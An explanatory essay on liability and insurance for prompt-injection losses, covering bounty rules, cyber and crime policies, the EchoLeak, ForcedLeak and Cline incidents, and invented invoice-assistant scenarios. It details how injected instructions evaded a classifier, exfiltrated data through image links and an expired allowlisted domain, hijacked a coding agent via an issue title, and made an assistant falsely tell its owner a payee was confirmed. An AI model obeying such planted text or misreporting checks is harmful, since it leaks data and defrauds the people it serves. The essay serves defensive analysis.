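*We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a Security Boulevard article by a writer from a security company, complains about how vendors responded when the company's researchers reported flaws in several AI tools. The flaws let outsiders steal data, exploit AI browsers or corrupt an assistant's memory. Vendors "almost universally" replied that the flaws weren't their problem, and often classed such attacks as social engineering or user error. This is one company's account, and the company doesn't name the vendors or say how many reports it made.

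Developers' published bounty rules cover only some prompt injections. Google's rules for AI products, announced in October 2025, exclude jailbreaks and prompt injections that only affect what the model says to the person who typed them. They do reward reports of attacks that leak a victim's data or take unauthorised actions in a victim's account. A standard example is an indirect injection that unlocks someone's smart door. OpenAI opened a safety bounty in March 2026 that covers third-party injections against its agents if the attack causes real harm and works at least half the time.

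These rules treat injection as a security flaw when it has a victim, which seems sensible. Requiring an attack to work half the time is harder to justify when criminals can send it in bulk. If a text fooled 5% of invoice assistants, a fraudster who sent it to 1,000 addresses could expect about 50 payments, but someone who reported it would earn nothing under that rule.

Bounties for a developer's own products also don't help much with the contractor's assistant. If the weakness is in the assistant's permissions, the developer can fairly say that fixing it is somebody else's job, and a small contractor is unlikely to offer its own bounty.

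### Insurance

Commercial general liability, the ordinary insurance policy for American businesses, covers claims by other people against the firm for injury, property damage and certain other wrongs such as libel. It doesn't cover money that a criminal takes from the firm itself.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to these policies. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry, published them as optional endorsements. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and the other covered wrongs if they arise out of generative AI. This changes little for the invoice assistant, because the policy would not have paid anyway, but it matters much more for an agent that controls equipment. If an injection turned off a building's heating and the pipes burst, a deployer with this exclusion might have to pay the neighbours'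 claims itself.

Crime and cyber policies are more relevant, because many cover computer fraud or fraudulent transfers. American courts have disagreed about how these policies apply when a fraudster tricks an employee into paying. In 2018, a federal appeals court made Travelers cover about $834,000 that a manufacturer, American Tooling Center, had sent to someone posing as its supplier. Two years earlier, another appeals court had ruled against the oil company Apache in a similar case, because it considered the fraudulent email only incidental to payments Apache's staff chose to make.

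A firm whose assistant was injected might have a better argument than Apache had, because the attacker's text manipulated the firm's computer system directly and no employee decided to pay. The insurer could answer that nobody broke into the system and that the firm's own authorised software sent the money. The outcome would probably depend on the policy's exact wording. Many policies also set a separate, lower limit for payments induced by deception, and some require the policyholder to confirm new bank details by telephone. A firm whose assistant skips that call could lose its cover.

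Some insurers have written AI into their policies. In 2024 Coalition, a cyber insurer unrelated to CoSAI, added wording that covers certain security failures caused by AI and fraudulent payment instructions made with AI, such as deepfakes. In the invoice attack, by contrast, a person may write the instruction and the AI obeys it, so the firm would need to ask whether the policy covers that too.

In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. That condition suits prompt injection less well than it suits a chatbot whose accuracy declines, because a model with a known failure rate of 0.2% is performing as expected when it follows one attack in 500.

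Insurers have good reason to be cautious about covering prompt injection, because a single attack text could lead many users of the same assistant to file claims at once. They can cover house fires cheaply because most fires happen independently.

A spending cap also affects how much an insurance policy pays. Suppose the firm's crime policy has a $5,000 deductible, the part of each loss that the firm pays itself. The policy might then pay $15,000 of a $20,000 loss. If the contractor limits each payment to $2,000, a single bad payment falls below the deductible and the policy pays nothing. The firm is still better off, because it loses $2,000 instead of $5,000.

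### Three incidents

#### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. An attacker could exploit it without the victim clicking anything. Researchers at Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in early 2025, and it became public that June as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

The attacker would send an employee an ordinary-looking email with instructions in it. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injections, but the researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's confidential files. The instructions made Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image. Microsoft's software removed many outside links from Copilot's answers,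 but it missed one way of writing them. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the data out through a Microsoft service that the browser's security policy allowed.

The classifier, the model, the link filter and the browser policy all failed in turn. All but the model were Microsoft's work as deployer, and Microsoft also chose which files the model could see alongside outsiders' emails. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers at its own expense, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customer had been affected. If criminals had found the flaw first, the companies whose files leaked would have borne most of the harm, although they could not have seen or fixed the flaw themselves.

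#### ForcedLeak

In September 2025, the security company Noma described a similar weakness in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents that work with customer records. Noma's researchers put instructions in a field of the kind of public web form that many companies use for sales enquiries, then waited for an employee to ask the agent about the enquiry. The agent then collected customer records and put them in the address of an image.

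Salesforce had a list of web addresses the software could send data to, which should have stopped the attack even if the model was fooled. But one domain on the list had expired, and the researchers bought it for about $5. Salesforce regained control of the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for agents' output.

After the model was fooled, a failure in ordinary software, which should be the most reliable layer, let the data leak. A list of approved destinations protects people only if its owner maintains it. The same is true of the firm's supplier file, where somebody has to remove suppliers that close their bank accounts or go out of business. Salesforce controlled its list, so its customers could not have corrected it.

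#### Cline

The third incident did reach users. Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, used a Claude-based assistant to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the assistant could run commands. In February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan published a way to hijack the assistant through a report's title and then reach the credentials that Cline used to release its software.

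Cline removed the assistant soon after Khan's post and tried to replace the credentials, but one old credential still worked. Eight days later an attacker used it to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent. People downloaded this version roughly 4,000 times in the approximately eight hours it was available. The attacker had apparently obtained the credential through the weakness that Khan described.

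A more resistant model might have ignored the text in the title, but Cline had given an assistant that read strangers' messages the ability to run commands and a route to the company's release system. Under Meta's Rule of Two, that assistant needed supervision. Cline paid for the investigation and repair, while its users had to find and remove OpenClaw, which they had not asked for. OpenClaw isn't malicious in itself, so the direct harm was probably modest, but the attacker could have installed something much worse.

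In all three incidents, the company that built the application made the main repair without having to wait for a better model. These cases became public partly because somebody could point to a specific flaw and a specific fix. If an attack only persuaded a model to make a bad payment, the victim might have no researcher to explain what happened. Public incidents therefore probably overstate how often the fault lies in the software around the model.

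### Three failures of the invoice assistant

Suppose again that the firm pays the developer $1,200 a year. It also paid the contractor $10,000 to build the assistant, under a contract that makes the contractor liable for carelessness up to that amount. These figures are invented. The table shows the best result the firm could reasonably hope for before insurance.

| Failure | Loss | Developer pays | Contractor pays | Firm pays |
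|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model obeys a crude attack that its developer said it resists | $20,000 | $1,200 | $10,000 | $8,800 |
| Contractor pasted invoices into the system prompt | $20,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Both took reasonable care and a new attack succeeded | $2,000 | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |

#### The model obeys a crude attack

The developer has announced that its model resists simple hidden instructions, and the contractor relied on that claim when it left out the supplier file. A fraudster then uses a plain line of white text to obtain $20,000.

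Under OpenAI's agreement, the firm could argue that the service didn't match its documentation. It would have to show that the announcement counts as documentation, which is doubtful for a system card or a blog post, and that the mismatch was material. One failure is weak evidence of that if the developer published a failure rate of 0.2%. If the contractor replayed the same invoice 100 times and the model paid the fraudster in 40 of those runs, the firm would have much better evidence. The developer could still reply that its figure was an average over many attacks and that this text was unusually effective.

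If the firm won, it would recover only $1,200 because of the limit, and it might get nothing if the arbitrator treated the stolen payment as an indirect loss. Anthropic's terms would give it no promise about quality to rely on, so its own share of the loss would rise to $10,000. The firm could recover more than either company's limit only in unusual circumstances, such as gross negligence by OpenAI.

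Although the developer's model made the obvious mistake, the contractor is in the weaker position because a cheap supplier file would have stopped the payment. The developer would probably retrain the model at its own expense, which would help future customers but wouldn't repay the contractor.

#### The contractor pasted invoices into the system prompt

Here the developer trained the model to give the system prompt more authority than a tool's output, and the contractor's code put each invoice in the system prompt. The model therefore treated the invoice text with the authority it was trained to give the system prompt.

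The developer would almost certainly pay nothing. OpenAI requires API customers to follow its documentation, and its promise about quality covers only customers who use the service as agreed. CoSAI makes the customer accountable for the system prompt on a managed platform. The contractor wrote the code, so the firm could recover $10,000 from it, the limit in their contract, but would lose the rest. If the contractor had professional liability insurance without an AI exclusion, its insurer might pay most of the $10,000.

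The result changes if someone else made the mistake. If an employee of the firm had pasted the invoices into a box for custom instructions, the firm would bear the whole $20,000, unless the contractor should have prevented it. If the firm had bought a finished assistant, CoSAI would make the seller accountable for the prompt, but the seller's contract would again determine how much it paid.

#### Both took reasonable care

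In the last case, the developer trained its model against a live attacker and published the results. The contractor labelled the invoices correctly, restricted payments to the supplier file, limited each payment to $2,000 and required approval for new payees. A criminal who has broken into a real supplier's mailbox sends an invoice containing a new kind of injection. The assistant then reports that the supplier has already confirmed the criminal's account by telephone. The owner approves the change, $2,000 goes to the criminal, and the real supplier complains the next day.

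Nobody has broken a contract, so the firm has no claim against either company. The loss is below the deductible on the firm's crime policy. Unless the bank can recall the money, the firm pays all $2,000, even though it did nothing that most people would call careless.

This is the smallest loss of the three, and only the firm pays for it. Limits that the contractor set before the attack protected the firm. Without the cap on payments, the same trick could have cost $20,000, and the firm would have depended on an insurer accepting that a payment approved by the firm's owner was computer fraud.
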